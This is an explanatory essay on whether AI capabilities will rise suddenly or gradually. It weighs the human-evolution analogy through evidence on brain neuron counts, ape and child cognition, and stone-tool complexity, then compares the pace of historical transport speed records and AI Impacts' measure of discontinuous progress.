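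He gives two reasons why this could happen. Natural selection doesn't favour skills that will only matter to distant descendants. It also works mainly on individuals, while much of the benefit of human intelligence goes to groups, so someone who passes on useful knowledge may gain almost nothing from it. When circumstances change, selection can start to favour a skill it didn't favour before, and the skill can then improve very quickly.

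AI developers try to make their systems useful from the beginning, so Christiano expects them to find the simple improvements early and usefulness to grow fairly steadily. He has suggested that a mind no more intelligent than a crow might do science better than humans if it were designed for science. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, later named this reasoning the "changing selection pressures argument", according to Issawiki's *Changing selection pressures argument*.

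In the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Rohin Shah illustrates the point with a student who spends years on physics and then learns abstract algebra unusually fast because of it. A graph of the student's skill at algebra would show a sudden jump, while a graph of their skill at physics would show steady progress. The jump happened because of the earlier work on physics, not because people learn algebra in jumps.

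Christiano also points out that the more probable his explanation is, the less anyone can learn from the human case. Suppose intelligence is either "lumpy", so that small design changes sometimes make an enormous difference to usefulness, or smooth, with a 50 per cent chance that changing selection would have produced a sudden jump even if it is smooth. The jump is then at most twice as likely if intelligence is lumpy as if it is smooth. Someone who was initially 25 per cent confident that intelligence is lumpy should be at most 40 per cent confident after taking the jump into account. If the chance of a jump in the smooth case were only 10 per cent, that person's confidence could rise to as much as 77 per cent.

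Much of the disagreement is about this number, which no one has measured. Yudkowsky answers that theories which explain away the few inconvenient cases are usually improbable.

### Does the objection explain the jump?

The objection shows that a jump could have happened even if intelligence is smooth. It explains the actual jump only if apes were just a few simple changes away from technology or cumulative culture, and selection didn't favour those changes.

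Ngo tests these assumptions in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). He considers three explanations for why other species have so little culture and gives each a probability: it isn't much use to them without better general and social skills (40 per cent), selection doesn't directly favour it (45 per cent), or it is too complex for them to evolve (15 per cent). Only the second fits Christiano's argument well. The other two suggest that usefulness can rise abruptly once other abilities are in place, which could also happen in AI.

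In the comments, Ngo suggests a hypothetical experiment that would distinguish the two views. Breeders would select monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation. If Christiano is right, the monkeys' progress should be much smoother than ours was. Shah expects this result, provided the breeders could reward early signs of intelligence and culture. Ngo leans slightly towards expecting progress about as abrupt as it was in humans.

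*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* treats the way natural selection works as some evidence for lumpiness. Offspring differ only slightly from their parents, so if intelligence rose rapidly, some small changes in design must have increased it a lot. A commenter replied that evolution may have started selecting for general intelligence very late, then made steady progress that only looks sudden on an evolutionary timescale. The fossils fit the reply better, since they show no clear jump in brain size, but they can't show whether the organisation of the brain changed more abruptly.

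The other half of Christiano's argument is that AI developers, unlike natural selection, will keep aiming at usefulness. Ngo gives only a 30 per cent chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement. As an example of an oversight, he notes that AI researchers dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early version in their book *Perceptrons*. If computing power keeps growing while an idea is overlooked, the idea may produce a much larger jump when somebody finally tries it.

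Shah thinks this misses the point because Christiano's argument depends on what developers select for, not on how well they select for it. Even clumsy developers would make fairly steady progress if they kept choosing the more useful system. Ngo's better reply is that developers often can't measure usefulness directly. They train systems to predict text or do well on tests and hope that the resulting skills carry over to other work, much as skills that helped hominins survive turned out to be useful for science.

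Both points have some merit. AI companies earn money from what their customers find useful, so the industry as a whole has a fairly direct reason to find useful improvements early. But a single training run can produce abilities nobody was aiming for. Christiano acknowledges such surprises and argues only that they largely disappear across the field.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered the objection in a 2021 exchange with Christiano. He argued that the human case is evidence about which designs for a mind are possible, whatever natural selection favoured at the time. Selection can't add very many genes in a few million years, yet a brain that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other hominins can also build nuclear plants. He concluded that some fairly small change to an ape's brain must make it far more general, and that AI researchers might come across such a change.

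This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the human case is irrelevant to AI, but it doesn't show how common such changes are. A single success proves that there is at least one route from an ape-like design to wide generality, but there could be thousands. It also doesn't show that AI developers will reach such a route before they have built many useful systems of other kinds. Yudkowsky himself accepts that current training methods, which learn relatively shallow patterns from huge amounts of data, might follow a different path, and that AI might first become general at a lower level of ability than humans did.

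The difference between human and chimpanzee brains is small compared with everything they have in common, but it could have built up in many steps. The earlier calculation leaves room for some 320 successive improvements, each worth a 3 per cent advantage, plus any that spread alongside them. If a company made hundreds of successive improvements to an AI system, it could release dozens of versions. Whether those versions would change the world gradually depends on how useful the intermediate ones were. The intermediate hominins are all extinct, so nobody can test how general their intelligence was.

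More recent versions of the argument rely less on brain growth. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* describes one in which evolution produced brains that learn much faster than evolution does. By analogy, training might produce something inside an AI that gains abilities faster than training adds them. The post rejects this analogy, arguing that the jump in human abilities had causes specific to evolution.

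Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the gap between apes and humans in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for general readers. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), Steven Byrnes is more specific. He thinks that human intelligence has a fairly simple core, that today's language models work differently, and that progress will be extremely fast once somebody discovers how to build that core. This makes Yudkowsky's "small change" something particular that researchers can look for. It also makes a fast takeoff depend on a future change of method, so steady progress with language models would not count against the idea, and fossil skulls can't test it either.

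### Why other animals did not do the same

If extra intelligence was so valuable, it's puzzling that only one lineage acquired so much of it. In a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the future of AI, argued that how much intelligence helps an animal depends on how it lives. Even among people, he noted, the reported correlation between IQ and job performance is around 0.6 or higher for scientists and doctors but only about 0.2 for simple, repetitive manual work. An animal that grazes all day, or has no hands, can do less with a good idea. Shulman guessed that the equivalent correlation for elephants or orcas might be 0.1 or 0.05, which would make intelligence 4 to 10 times less valuable to them.

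Big animals can also support a big brain more easily. An elephant weighs about 40 times as much as a person, but energy use rises more slowly than weight, roughly in proportion to weight raised to the power of two-thirds or three-quarters. The elephant therefore uses about 12 to 16 times as much energy, and a brain that uses 20 watts, like ours, would take up a much smaller share of it. On these figures, the smaller energy burden more than makes up for the smaller benefit, and selection should have favored more intelligence than elephants evolved. Shulman said he did not find such explanations fully satisfying. The correlations for animals are also guesses, and animals that do a job better don't necessarily leave more offspring.

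Brains of the same weight can also contain very different numbers of neurons. Shulman cited the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, whose work shows that brain weight scales with the number of neurons to the power of 1.6 in rodents and about 1.1 in primates. A rodent needs a brain about 40 times as heavy to have ten times as many neurons, while a primate needs one only about 13 times as heavy. A capuchin monkey's 52 g brain has more than three times as many neurons in its cortex as the 76 g brain of a capybara, a large rodent. An elephant's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human's, but 98 per cent of them are in the cerebellum, where they may help to control the trunk.

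These comparisons make it harder to generalise from hominins. Their lineage could add neurons using relatively few resources, had hands to carry out plans and lived in a way that rewarded planning. The returns they got from larger brains depended on those conditions. A rodent would have needed far more resources to add the same number of neurons. An AI developer pays for chips and electricity and can choose which problems to work on, so its costs and returns are different again.

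### A sample of one

The existence of humans doesn't show that intelligence evolves easily, because only an intelligent species can ask how hard it was to evolve. Even if intelligence almost never evolves, anyone asking the question will come from one of the few planets where it did.

Yudkowsky summarises a 2012 analysis of this problem by Shulman and Bostrom using the example of people trying to pick five locks in five hours. Each lock takes more than five hours on average, and some take a hundred. Very few people open all five, but those who do spend about as long on the hardest lock as on the others. Suppose one lock takes anything from 0 to 200 hours and another from 0 to 20, with all times in each range equally likely. Among people who open both in exactly two hours, every way of dividing the two hours is equally common, so we can't tell from their times which lock was harder.

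If the evolution of intelligence required several very unlikely steps, those steps should be spread fairly evenly over the history of life. With five such steps in about four billion years, the average gap would be more than 600 million years. *Australopithecus* became *Homo sapiens* in about three million years, and the chance that a particular gap would be that short is about 0.4 per cent. Yudkowsky concludes that this stretch was probably not one of the very unlikely steps, although some may have come before it.

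The calculation depends on when the wait began. If the unlikely step could have begun with any small, mouse-like mammal, the wait was more like 50 million years, and the chance of a gap that short rises to about 6 per cent. Yudkowsky calls this improbable but not quite impossible.

Even if the last stretch was not extraordinarily unlikely, there is still ordinary selection bias. People study brain growth in the human lineage because that lineage ended up with large brains and technology, which not every hominin lineage did. If the ancestors of *Homo floresiensis* lost half their brain volume on Flores, then the benefits of a larger brain there did not justify the energy it used. Applying Yudkowsky's energy argument to that island would lead to the opposite conclusion about the returns on intelligence.

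## Brains or culture: evidence from living apes and stone tools

Humans had large brains long before they had farms or machines. Farming began only about 12,000 years ago, and industry about 250 years ago. Average brain size has stayed level or fallen since the first farms, so bigger brains can't explain what people have achieved in that time.

Culture is the usual explanation. Many animals have culture in the broad sense that they learn habits from one another. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* distinguishes this from cumulative culture, in which each generation builds on what it inherited until people depend on skills that nobody could have invented alone.

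If a moderately better brain was enough to give humans their lead, a moderately better AI might pull ahead just as suddenly. But if the lead came from a new ability to accumulate knowledge, the precedent applies mainly to an AI that has yet to gain that ability.

Key (2026), in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, gives the dates for the early tools and fire in this table:

| Event | Years ago |
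|---|---|
| Oldest known stone tools (Lomekwi, Kenya) | 3.3 million |
| Simple flaked tools of the Oldowan type | from 2.9 million |
| Acheulean hand-axes | from 1.75 million |
| First certain use of fire | 780,000 |
| First stone tools clearly too complex to invent alone | 600,000 |
| First skulls within today's range of volume (*Homo heidelbergensis*) | 600,000–200,000 |
| Largest average brain size | 50,000–10,000 |
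| Farming | 12,000 |
| Industry | 250 |

### A scaled-up primate brain

The human brain might be exceptional in some way that skulls don't show. Counting neurons is one way to check. Researchers turn brain tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei, mark the ones from neurons, and estimate how many neurons there were.

Primates fit far more neurons into a given weight of brain than rodents do. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, examined whether humans also fit in more than other primates. She worked out how brain weight rises with neuron number in nonhuman primates and used the result to predict how many neurons a 1.5 kg primate brain would contain. She did the same for a hypothetical rodent with a brain of that weight.

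| Billions of neurons | Rodent, predicted | Primate, predicted | Human, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 12 | 93 | 86 |
| Cerebral cortex | 2 | 25 | 16 |
| Cerebellum | 10 | 61 | 69 |

The human brain has 92 per cent of the neurons predicted for a primate. The cortex, which people usually credit with our intelligence, has about a third fewer neurons than predicted. Each prediction comes from its own formula, so the parts don't add up exactly to the total. The cortex makes up 82 per cent of the brain's weight but has only 19 per cent of its neurons, and the cortex has a similar share of the neurons in many other mammals. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* also finds that the human ratio of cortical neurons to those outside the cortex and cerebellum is normal for a primate, and not the highest.

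The widely cited figure of 86 billion neurons is uncertain because it comes from only four men, whose counts ranged from 79 to 95 billion. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) calculated that a sample this small only narrows the male average to between about 73 and 99 billion. Another group used the same method on five elderly women and got an average of 67 billion, and nobody has explained the difference. Among the women, the lightest brain (1,014 g) had 72 billion neurons, more than the 63 billion in the heaviest (1,403 g).

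The women's brains averaged 1,291 g, for which the primate formula predicts about 81 billion neurons. They had about 17 per cent fewer than predicted, compared with 8 per cent fewer for the men. The formula could be inaccurate, because it is also based on small samples, but neither result is evidence that humans have extra neurons for their brain size.

Humans do have a large total number of neurons. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* gives estimates of 28 billion neurons for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas, and a human brain has roughly three times as many as either. But Herculano-Houzel points out that a gorilla's brain is also about three times the size of a baboon's, with about three times as many neurons, and gorillas have no technological advantage over baboons close to the one humans have over gorillas.

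She suggests that ability may grow exponentially with the number of neurons, or jump once the number passes some threshold. If so, the human case would be a good precedent for a sudden gain from scaling up an existing design, which is close to what AI developers do when they train a larger model of the same kind. But we can't test the idea with neuron counts, because they don't measure ability.

### Apes and small children

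If tripling the number of neurons improved thinking in general, young children should outperform apes at most mental tasks. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* with 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but were years away from school. The apes lived in sanctuaries and a care centre in Africa and Indonesia and had grown up in close contact with people.

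All of them attempted the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours in total. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or choosing the larger of two quantities. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying a demonstrated solution.

| Correct responses (%) | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
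| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding others' goals and gaze | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Children and chimpanzees both scored 68 per cent on the physical tasks, but on the social tasks the children scored 74 per cent and the chimpanzees 36. About two-thirds of that gap comes from social learning, where an experimenter demonstrated a simple but non-obvious solution to a problem. Children scored 86 per cent on this part and chimpanzees 10. Without it, the gap on the social tasks shrinks from 38 points to about 20. Each participant had only three social learning trials, but with more than 200 participants, the difference is far too large to be chance.

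The tie on physical tasks is less certain. Chimpanzees succeeded 74 per cent of the time at using a stick to reach a reward, compared with 23 per cent for the children, and this single-trial task counts for a quarter of the causality score. On the other three causality tasks, the children averaged 80 per cent and the chimpanzees 63. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans may have a general talent for understanding hidden causes, including other people's intentions. On most of the physical tasks, participants could also choose correctly by chance, which would tend to bring the two groups' scores closer together.

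The human demonstrators may have given the children an advantage as well. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies using these social tasks found no sign that having a human demonstrator mattered. The apes were also bolder than the children around new people and objects.

Even with these reservations, the copying result fits the cultural explanation well. Small children are not much better than chimpanzees at many practical problems, but they are far better at learning from someone who knows the answer. Adults' other advantages over chimpanzees could then come largely from decades of such learning. But social skill alone isn't enough to accumulate technology. Domestic dogs do better than chimpanzees on social tasks and worse on physical ones, and they have not accumulated any.

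### Counting the steps in a stone tool

Tests on living animals can't date the start of cumulative culture. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, looked for its beginnings in the archaeological record. They counted the steps in each method of making a stone tool. Their sample had 62 methods from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology traced back*.

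They also needed to know how complex a tool can be when its maker has inherited no know-how. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) describes this baseline, which combined tools used by non-human primates, flint-working attempts by people with no experience, and random flaking. These took between one and six steps.

| Period | Steps |
|---|---|
| Baseline without cumulative culture | 1–6 |
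| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2–4 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4–7 |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5–18 |

Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago* describes a 2.6-million-year-old sharpened flake from Ethiopia that took three steps to make and a blade made in Finland about 10,000 years ago that took 19. Neanderthals made tools that took 9 to 13 steps, so cumulative culture may have begun before their line separated from ours.

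The date of 600,000 years ago is best read as the latest plausible one, because rope, nets and most wooden objects have rotted away and may have become complex earlier. Key lists regular production of bone tools by 1.5 million years ago and carefully planned production of large flakes by about 900,000 years ago. The baseline may also overestimate what early hominins could do without being taught, since modern people who have never worked flint still have modern brains and grew up surrounded by manufactured things. In *Naïve, unenculturated chimpanzees fail to make and use flaked stone tools* (2021), untrained chimpanzees did not make or use sharp flakes. Even a three-step tool may therefore have been more than an early hominin could invent alone.

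The size of the increase depends on how one measures complexity. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* counts the levels of smaller tasks nested within larger ones. It gives 4 levels for striking an Oldowan flake and 6 for a late Acheulean one, a much smaller rise than from 4 steps to 18.

### Traditions that do not accumulate

Hominins could pass on skills long before they improved them much. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) found no gap between the dates of African Oldowan sites long enough to suggest that toolmakers had lost the knowledge. If they never lost it, they passed on the craft for around a million years while adding very little to it.

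Chimpanzees have long-standing traditions too. They were cracking nuts with stones at sites in the Taï Forest of Côte d'Ivoire more than 4,000 years ago (Proffitt 2018). Most of the chimpanzees in a study of tool use grouped their actions into repeatable chunks, much as people do (Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior, *Chimps organize behaviors too*). The evidence that any of this accumulates is weaker. *Complexity and technological evolution* (2017) reports that a review of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys, macaques and crows found it inconclusive. The paper also doubts that anyone had properly shown rising complexity in human technology, a doubt that Paige and Perreault's step counts partly answer.

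Brains and culture probably helped each other, so it would be wrong to treat them as rival explanations. In Gingerich's series of skulls, brain size began to rise again about 700,000 years ago, close to when stone tools became more complex. Key describes a possible mechanism in which better techniques brought richer food, which could feed a larger brain, which could learn still better techniques. The dates are too uncertain to show which change came first.

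The change was also very slow by human standards. More than 23,000 generations passed between 600,000 years ago and the first farms. If cumulative culture was a threshold, crossing it produced nothing like an explosion for more than half a million years.

### A gain that comes only once

A simple model shows why accumulation might still count as a threshold. Suppose each generation discovers one unit of know-how and passes on a fixed share of everything it knows. The total settles at 1 / (1 − share passed on):

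| Share passed on | Know-how at which the total settles |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 95% | 20 |
| 99% | 100 |

Individuals are no more inventive in the last row than in the first. Going from nothing to 90 per cent multiplies what they know by ten, and a lineage can make that gain only once. If most of the human lead came from such a gain, an AI that can already accumulate knowledge cannot make an equivalent leap.

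*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) makes this argument in detail. In most species, what an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies, because the genes its offspring inherit cannot carry that learning. Pope supposes that a brain updates itself twice a second for 20 years, or about 1.2 billion times, while natural selection makes one small change to the species. If culture saved only one ten-thousandth of that learning, knowledge would build up about 100,000 times faster than evolution could add it. On this account, brains improved smoothly throughout, and human abilities rose sharply once culture let people pass on what they had learned.

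The figure of 100,000 is only illustrative, because it depends on the assumption that one update to a brain is worth at least as much as one generation of selection, and nobody has measured either. Stone tools suggest that early culture was much slower. At 100,000 times the speed of evolution, one generation of culture would equal two million years of natural selection, yet the number of steps needed to make the most complex tools took hundreds of thousands of years to rise from 7 to 18. Tools are a small part of what people learn, but the barrier still seems to have come down gradually.

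Pope's more important claim is that AI training never had the barrier. Developers put most of their computing power into one large model, which keeps what it learns, rather than training vast numbers of short-lived models, deleting them all, and keeping a slight change to the starting design. Researchers have tried nested training, in which an outer process adjusts how an inner one learns. One method used 10 to 40 times as much computing power in the inner process as in the outer one, but later work removed nearly all of the inner process and got about the same performance.

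Pope argues that little is lost when new models start from scratch, as they usually do, because each leading model uses several times as much computing power as the last. This practice still resembles the waste he attributes to evolution. If every model used ten times as much computing power as its predecessor, all the earlier ones together would have used about 11 per cent as much as the newest. With a factor of three, they would have used 50 per cent. Reusing all of that computation perfectly would help, but the gain would be far smaller than 100,000-fold.

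Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible, because AI could speed up AI research or AI systems could collect new training data for themselves faster than human scientists do. He expects either route to produce a smaller jump than culture did, and he thinks researchers can study that jump in advance on existing systems.

Language models support the central part of this argument. They learn from text, which is one of the main ways people store what earlier generations learned, so even the first ones started with accumulated knowledge that no ape has. But if a model works out a good method during a long task without any change to its weights (the numbers that store what it learned in training), the method is lost when the task ends unless somebody saves notes or trains a model on the record.

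Finding a better way to keep such learning could bring a real jump in ability. The jump would probably be smaller than the one Pope describes in humans, because developers can already train on records of past work, whereas apes had no way to store what they learned in their genes.

### Did evolution miss a simple change?

Pope's argument starts from the point where culture began to accumulate, while Ngo asks why apes never reached that point. Ngo gives a 50 per cent chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees, or some other animal, much better at accumulating culture. By "simple" he means roughly what 100,000 years of moderately strong selection for early forms of culture could achieve. That period is about 4,000 generations, long enough for four or five of the mutations in Yudkowsky's example to spread one after another.

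Natural selection might not have favoured such changes, because teachers gain little from teaching, language is useless to the first animal that has it if no others understand, and a listener can never be sure that a speaker is honest. Ngo doesn't find these obstacles decisive, since chimpanzees and other animals have evolved altruistic behaviour despite similar ones, perhaps towards close relatives first.

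The tests on apes favour the idea that a simple change made culture accumulate. In them, chimpanzees match small children at tracking objects and comparing quantities but hardly ever copy a solution, as if they lacked one important ability. The stone tools are evidence against a simple change. *Homo erectus* had a brain more than twice the size of a chimpanzee's and used stone tools for over a million years, so better copying should have helped it a lot. Its tools nevertheless stayed close to the baseline. If a simple change would have made its culture accumulate, selection had plenty of time to produce it. This suggests that cumulative culture needed several other abilities first, unless the progress was in materials that have rotted.

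Neither answer settles how fast AI will improve, because abilities that are useful only in combination could produce a jump in AI too. An overlooked simple change fits Christiano's argument better, but AI developers could also overlook one. Ngo doubts that anybody would have predicted large benefits from cultural learning in chimpanzees before seeing an example.

Ngo argues that the benefits might arrive abruptly even if abilities improve smoothly. Raising the chance of copying a skill correctly from 90 to 95 per cent doubles the average number of times individuals pass it on before someone gets it wrong, and also doubles the total in the table above. A commenter objected that catching a fish is easier to copy than building a house, so different skills would become teachable at different times as copying improved, and the overall gain could be gradual. Ngo agreed this was a good point and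 called his own argument suggestive rather than conclusive.

Language models, at least, learn to imitate from the start, because they are trained to predict what people wrote. Any ability that developers are still overlooking must therefore be something else, perhaps the ability to keep learning from experience after training.

### Copying skills whole

Yudkowsky answers the one-time-gain argument by saying that humans may be only slightly past the threshold, since machines can copy skills whole and people can't. A chess champion can write books and coach pupils, but each pupil still needs years of practice, and most never become champions. In the model above, humans might be at 90 or 95 per cent, with most of the possible gain still ahead.

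With perfect copying, the total in that model grows forever, but only by one unit per generation. Better copying therefore makes progress accelerate only if existing knowledge also helps people or machines discover more. Yudkowsky's point is a good reason to expect machines to go far beyond us, but a weaker reason to expect them to do so suddenly.

Language models already have part of this advantage. Anyone with a model's weights can make another copy with all the same skills, which makes copying an important source of AI labour. The earliest neural networks could also be copied exactly, though they could do very little. AI has therefore had exact copying from the beginning, so no future system will suddenly gain it.

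Moving a skill between models with different designs is harder, because there is no reliable way to extract it from one and install it in the other. Developers usually train the new model on human text again, or on the old model's answers, which is closer to teaching than to copying. Text also leaves out whatever its writers couldn't put into words, so a model trained on it misses some of what human teaching fails to pass on.

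AI's progress up to human level is a poor guide to its progress afterwards, because models get there by learning from text. A model in training can absorb in months what people took thousands of years to work out. When leading models passed domain experts on technical benchmarks in 2025, each expert had read only a small part of what the models had, so a model could beat all of them without knowing anything new to humanity. To go beyond what people already know, models have to make discoveries and check them, which may be much slower than reading.

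## Speed records: how transport passed people and animals

Speed is much easier to measure than intelligence, and most transport records have exact dates. These records show how long machines took to catch up with animals and how much faster the machines became afterwards.

| Year | Person, animal or machine | Speed (mph) | Type of measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Adult walking | 3 | Usual pace |
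| 2009 | Usain Bolt | 23 | Average over 100 m |
| – | Galloping horse | 25–30 | Ordinary gallop |
| – | Quarter horse, bred for sprinting | 55 | Peak |
| 2012 | Cheetah | 61 | Peak |
| 1770 | Cugnot's steam wagon | about 2 | Average |
| 1804 | Trevithick's locomotive | 2.4 | Average with a heavy load |
| 1829 | Stephenson's *Rocket* | 30 | Peak |
| 1854 | Bristol and Exeter Railway locomotive | 82 | Peak, downhill |
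| 1899 | *La Jamais Contente*, an electric car | 66 | Timed run |
| 1903 | Wright Flyer | 30 | Peak |
| 1919 | Alcock and Brown's bomber | 122 | Average across the Atlantic |
| 1928 | Macchi M.52bis seaplane | 319 | Timed run |
| 1935 | Campbell's *Blue Bird* car | 301 | Timed run |
| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 jet | 1,132 | Timed run |
| 1961 | Vostok 1 spacecraft | about 17,000 | In orbit |
| 1969 | Apollo 10 | 24,791 | Peak, returning from the Moon |
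| 2026 | Artemis II | 24,664 | Peak, returning from the Moon |

The animal speeds are less certain than most of the machine speeds. Human walking pace is well established. *Validity of Linear and Nonlinear Measures of Gait Variability* cites an average of 1.37 metres per second for adults aged 20 to 40, from a meta-analysis of 23,000 people. But *Dynamic similarity and the peculiar allometry of maximum running speed* says that reliable top speeds may exist only for racehorses, racing dogs and elite sprinters, because nobody can tell whether other animals were running as fast as they could.

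The cheetah's 61 mph comes from a radar-timed run in 2012, described in *How Fast Can a Human Run?* Wild cheetahs seem to run more slowly when they hunt. *Cheetahs, Acinonyx jubatus, balance turn capacity with pace when chasing prey* tracked six chases by GPS. The fastest speed was 42 mph, and the top speed in a hunt averaged 29 mph, which *Rocket* had matched in 1829. Locomotives did not exceed 61 mph until around 1850.

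### Passing the horse

Machines went from walking pace to the speed of a galloping horse in 25 years, passing the fastest human sprinters along the way. In 1804 Richard Trevithick's locomotive pulled ten tons of iron and about 70 people along a Welsh tramway at walking pace. In 1829 *Rocket* reached 30 mph at the Rainhill trials, a contest to choose engines for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway. The increase took 59 years if counted from Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot's steam wagon of 1770.

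The speeds for 1804 and 1829 aren't quite comparable, because the first is an average with a heavy load and the second is a peak. *Rocket* averaged about 12 mph when it pulled a load at Rainhill. By that measure, locomotives became five times faster in 25 years, not twelve times.

Aircraft reached ten times the speed of a galloping horse in 1928, after another 99 years. Cars followed in 1935, when Malcolm Campbell drove at 301 mph on the Bonneville Salt Flats in Utah, according to Discovery UK's *Land Speed Records*. The top speed of people in vehicles doubled about every 29 years between 1829 and 1928, then every six or seven years between 1928 and 1969. Over the full 140 years it rose about 800-fold, doubling every 14 years on average.

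### No faster since 1969

Artemis II's crew returned from the Moon in April 2026 at 24,664 mph. Only the three Apollo 10 astronauts, in May 1969, have travelled faster, according to collectSPACE's *Artemis II crew flew fast, earned patch* (2026). Other speed records are also decades old. No passenger liner has beaten the *United States*, which took the Atlantic record in 1952. An SR-71 spy plane set the transatlantic flight record in 1974, and another set the official airspeed record of 2,193 mph in 1976.

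If crewed speed had kept doubling every 14 years after 1969, the Artemis crew would have travelled at about 380,000 mph. At the faster growth rate seen after 1928, they would have travelled at more than ten million mph.

Earth's gravity accelerates a spacecraft returning from the Moon to about 25,000 mph, and nobody has sent people any farther, so better engines alone would not have raised the record much. Artemis II might have gone slightly faster than Apollo 10, but IFLScience reports that NASA chose a gentler re-entry after problems with the heat shield on Artemis I. In passenger flight, cost mattered more than physics. Concorde crossed the Atlantic at about twice the speed of an ordinary airliner, but airlines retired it in 2003 and did not replace it with anything as fast.

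Uncrewed spacecraft have gone much faster. The Parker Solar Probe reached about 430,000 mph relative to the Sun in 2024, mostly because the Sun's gravity accelerated it. That is close to what the 14-year doubling predicts, but the match is partly a coincidence, since the earlier records measure speed relative to the Earth. Whether speed has levelled off therefore depends on whether uncrewed vehicles count.

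When locomotives became faster than horses, forecasters could not tell from that alone where the growth in speed would end. A forecast in 1829 that machines would level off just above the horse's speed would have been too low by a factor of about 800, and a forecast in 1969 that growth would continue would have been too high by a factor of at least 15. AI could likewise keep improving long after it passes people at some task, then stop because nobody needs more or because of a limit that had not mattered before.

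### Measuring a jump

Crewed speed could have risen 800-fold in small steps or in a few large jumps. To find out how often technology jumps, AI Impacts applied its measure, years of earlier progress delivered at once, to many historical records. The full formula, from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, also subtracts the time since the last record:

size of jump in years = (new record − last record) / earlier progress per year − years since last record

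Suppose the last record was 600 units, set five years ago, and progress had been two units a year. A new record of 800 adds 200 units, which would have taken 100 years at that rate. It took five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of at least ten years "substantial" and one of at least 100 years "large". If earlier progress looks exponential, AI Impacts calculates the jump from percentage growth instead of a fixed number of units a year.

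The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was one of the largest jumps in transport speed. In 1909 a ship held the speed record for the crossing, the liner *Mauretania*, which averaged 26 knots. In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in a modified bomber at 106 knots. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* measures this jump as 351 years of progress at past rates.

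We can check that figure roughly with one older record. The *Great Western* crossed at 10 knots in 1843, so liners gained 16 knots over the next 66 years, or 0.24 knots a year. The flight added 80 knots, which would have taken about 329 years at that rate. Ten years had already passed since the *Mauretania*'s record, which leaves a jump of about 319 years. If liners were instead getting faster by a constant percentage, about 1.5 per cent a year, the jump was only 87 years and would not count as large.

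### Why the Atlantic record jumped

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains that the Atlantic speed record jumped in 1919 because aircraft could finally fly far enough to cross, not because they had suddenly become faster. The Wright Flyer's top speed in 1903 was about 30 mph, roughly the average speed of the fastest liner in 1909, so if it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. But early aircraft flew a few hundred feet, and a non-stop crossing required about 1,600 miles. Aircraft became much faster while their range was still too short, so the first non-stop crossing added all of those gains to the record at once.

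An aircraft's range greatly affected how quickly it could cross the Atlantic. A few weeks before Alcock and Brown's flight, a plane that made stops along the way took more than ten days, about twice as long as a fast liner.

People who followed aviation could have seen the jump coming, though someone who watched only the Atlantic record would have had no warning. A French racing plane had flown at 127 mph in 1913, slightly faster than Alcock and Brown's average. From then on it was clear that aircraft would easily beat ships once they could fly far enough.

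Missiles caused a similar jump in 1957. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it has to be going very fast when its engines stop. Grace estimates that crossing even the narrowest part of the Atlantic takes about 7,000 knots, so the first missile with enough range was certain to break the existing record by a huge margin. AI Impacts (2015) includes both events in its series for the speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic, with 351 years for the 1919 flight and about 500 for the Soviet R-7 missile. Grace thinks an observer could plausibly have predicted the missile jump from the rising speed of rockets.

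These are the jumps of ten years or more since 1800 in the passenger and military series:

| Year | Machine | Speed (knots) | Jump (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1884 | Steamship *Oregon* | 18.6 | 10 |
| 1919 | Alcock and Brown's bomber | 106 | 351 |
| 1938 | Focke-Wulf Condor | 174 | 19 |
| 1945 | Lockheed Constellation | 288 | 25 |
| 1957 | R-7 missile (military only) | about 10,000 | about 500 |
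| 1973 | Concorde (passenger only) | 1,035 | 19 |
| 1974 | SR-71 (passenger only) | 1,569 | 21 |

AI Impacts measures a jump by how unusual the gain was compared with earlier progress, not by its size in knots or how much it mattered. Concorde was almost ten times as fast as Alcock and Brown's bomber but produced a far smaller jump, because aircraft had already been improving quickly.

Airspeed records, which ignore range, show no such jump around 1919. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds only one jump of more than ten years between 1903 and 1976. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, raised the record from 822 to 1,132 mph, about 19 years ahead of the earlier trend of 16 mph a year. The record then rose by an average of 129 mph a year until 1965 and about 11 mph a year from 1965 to 1976.

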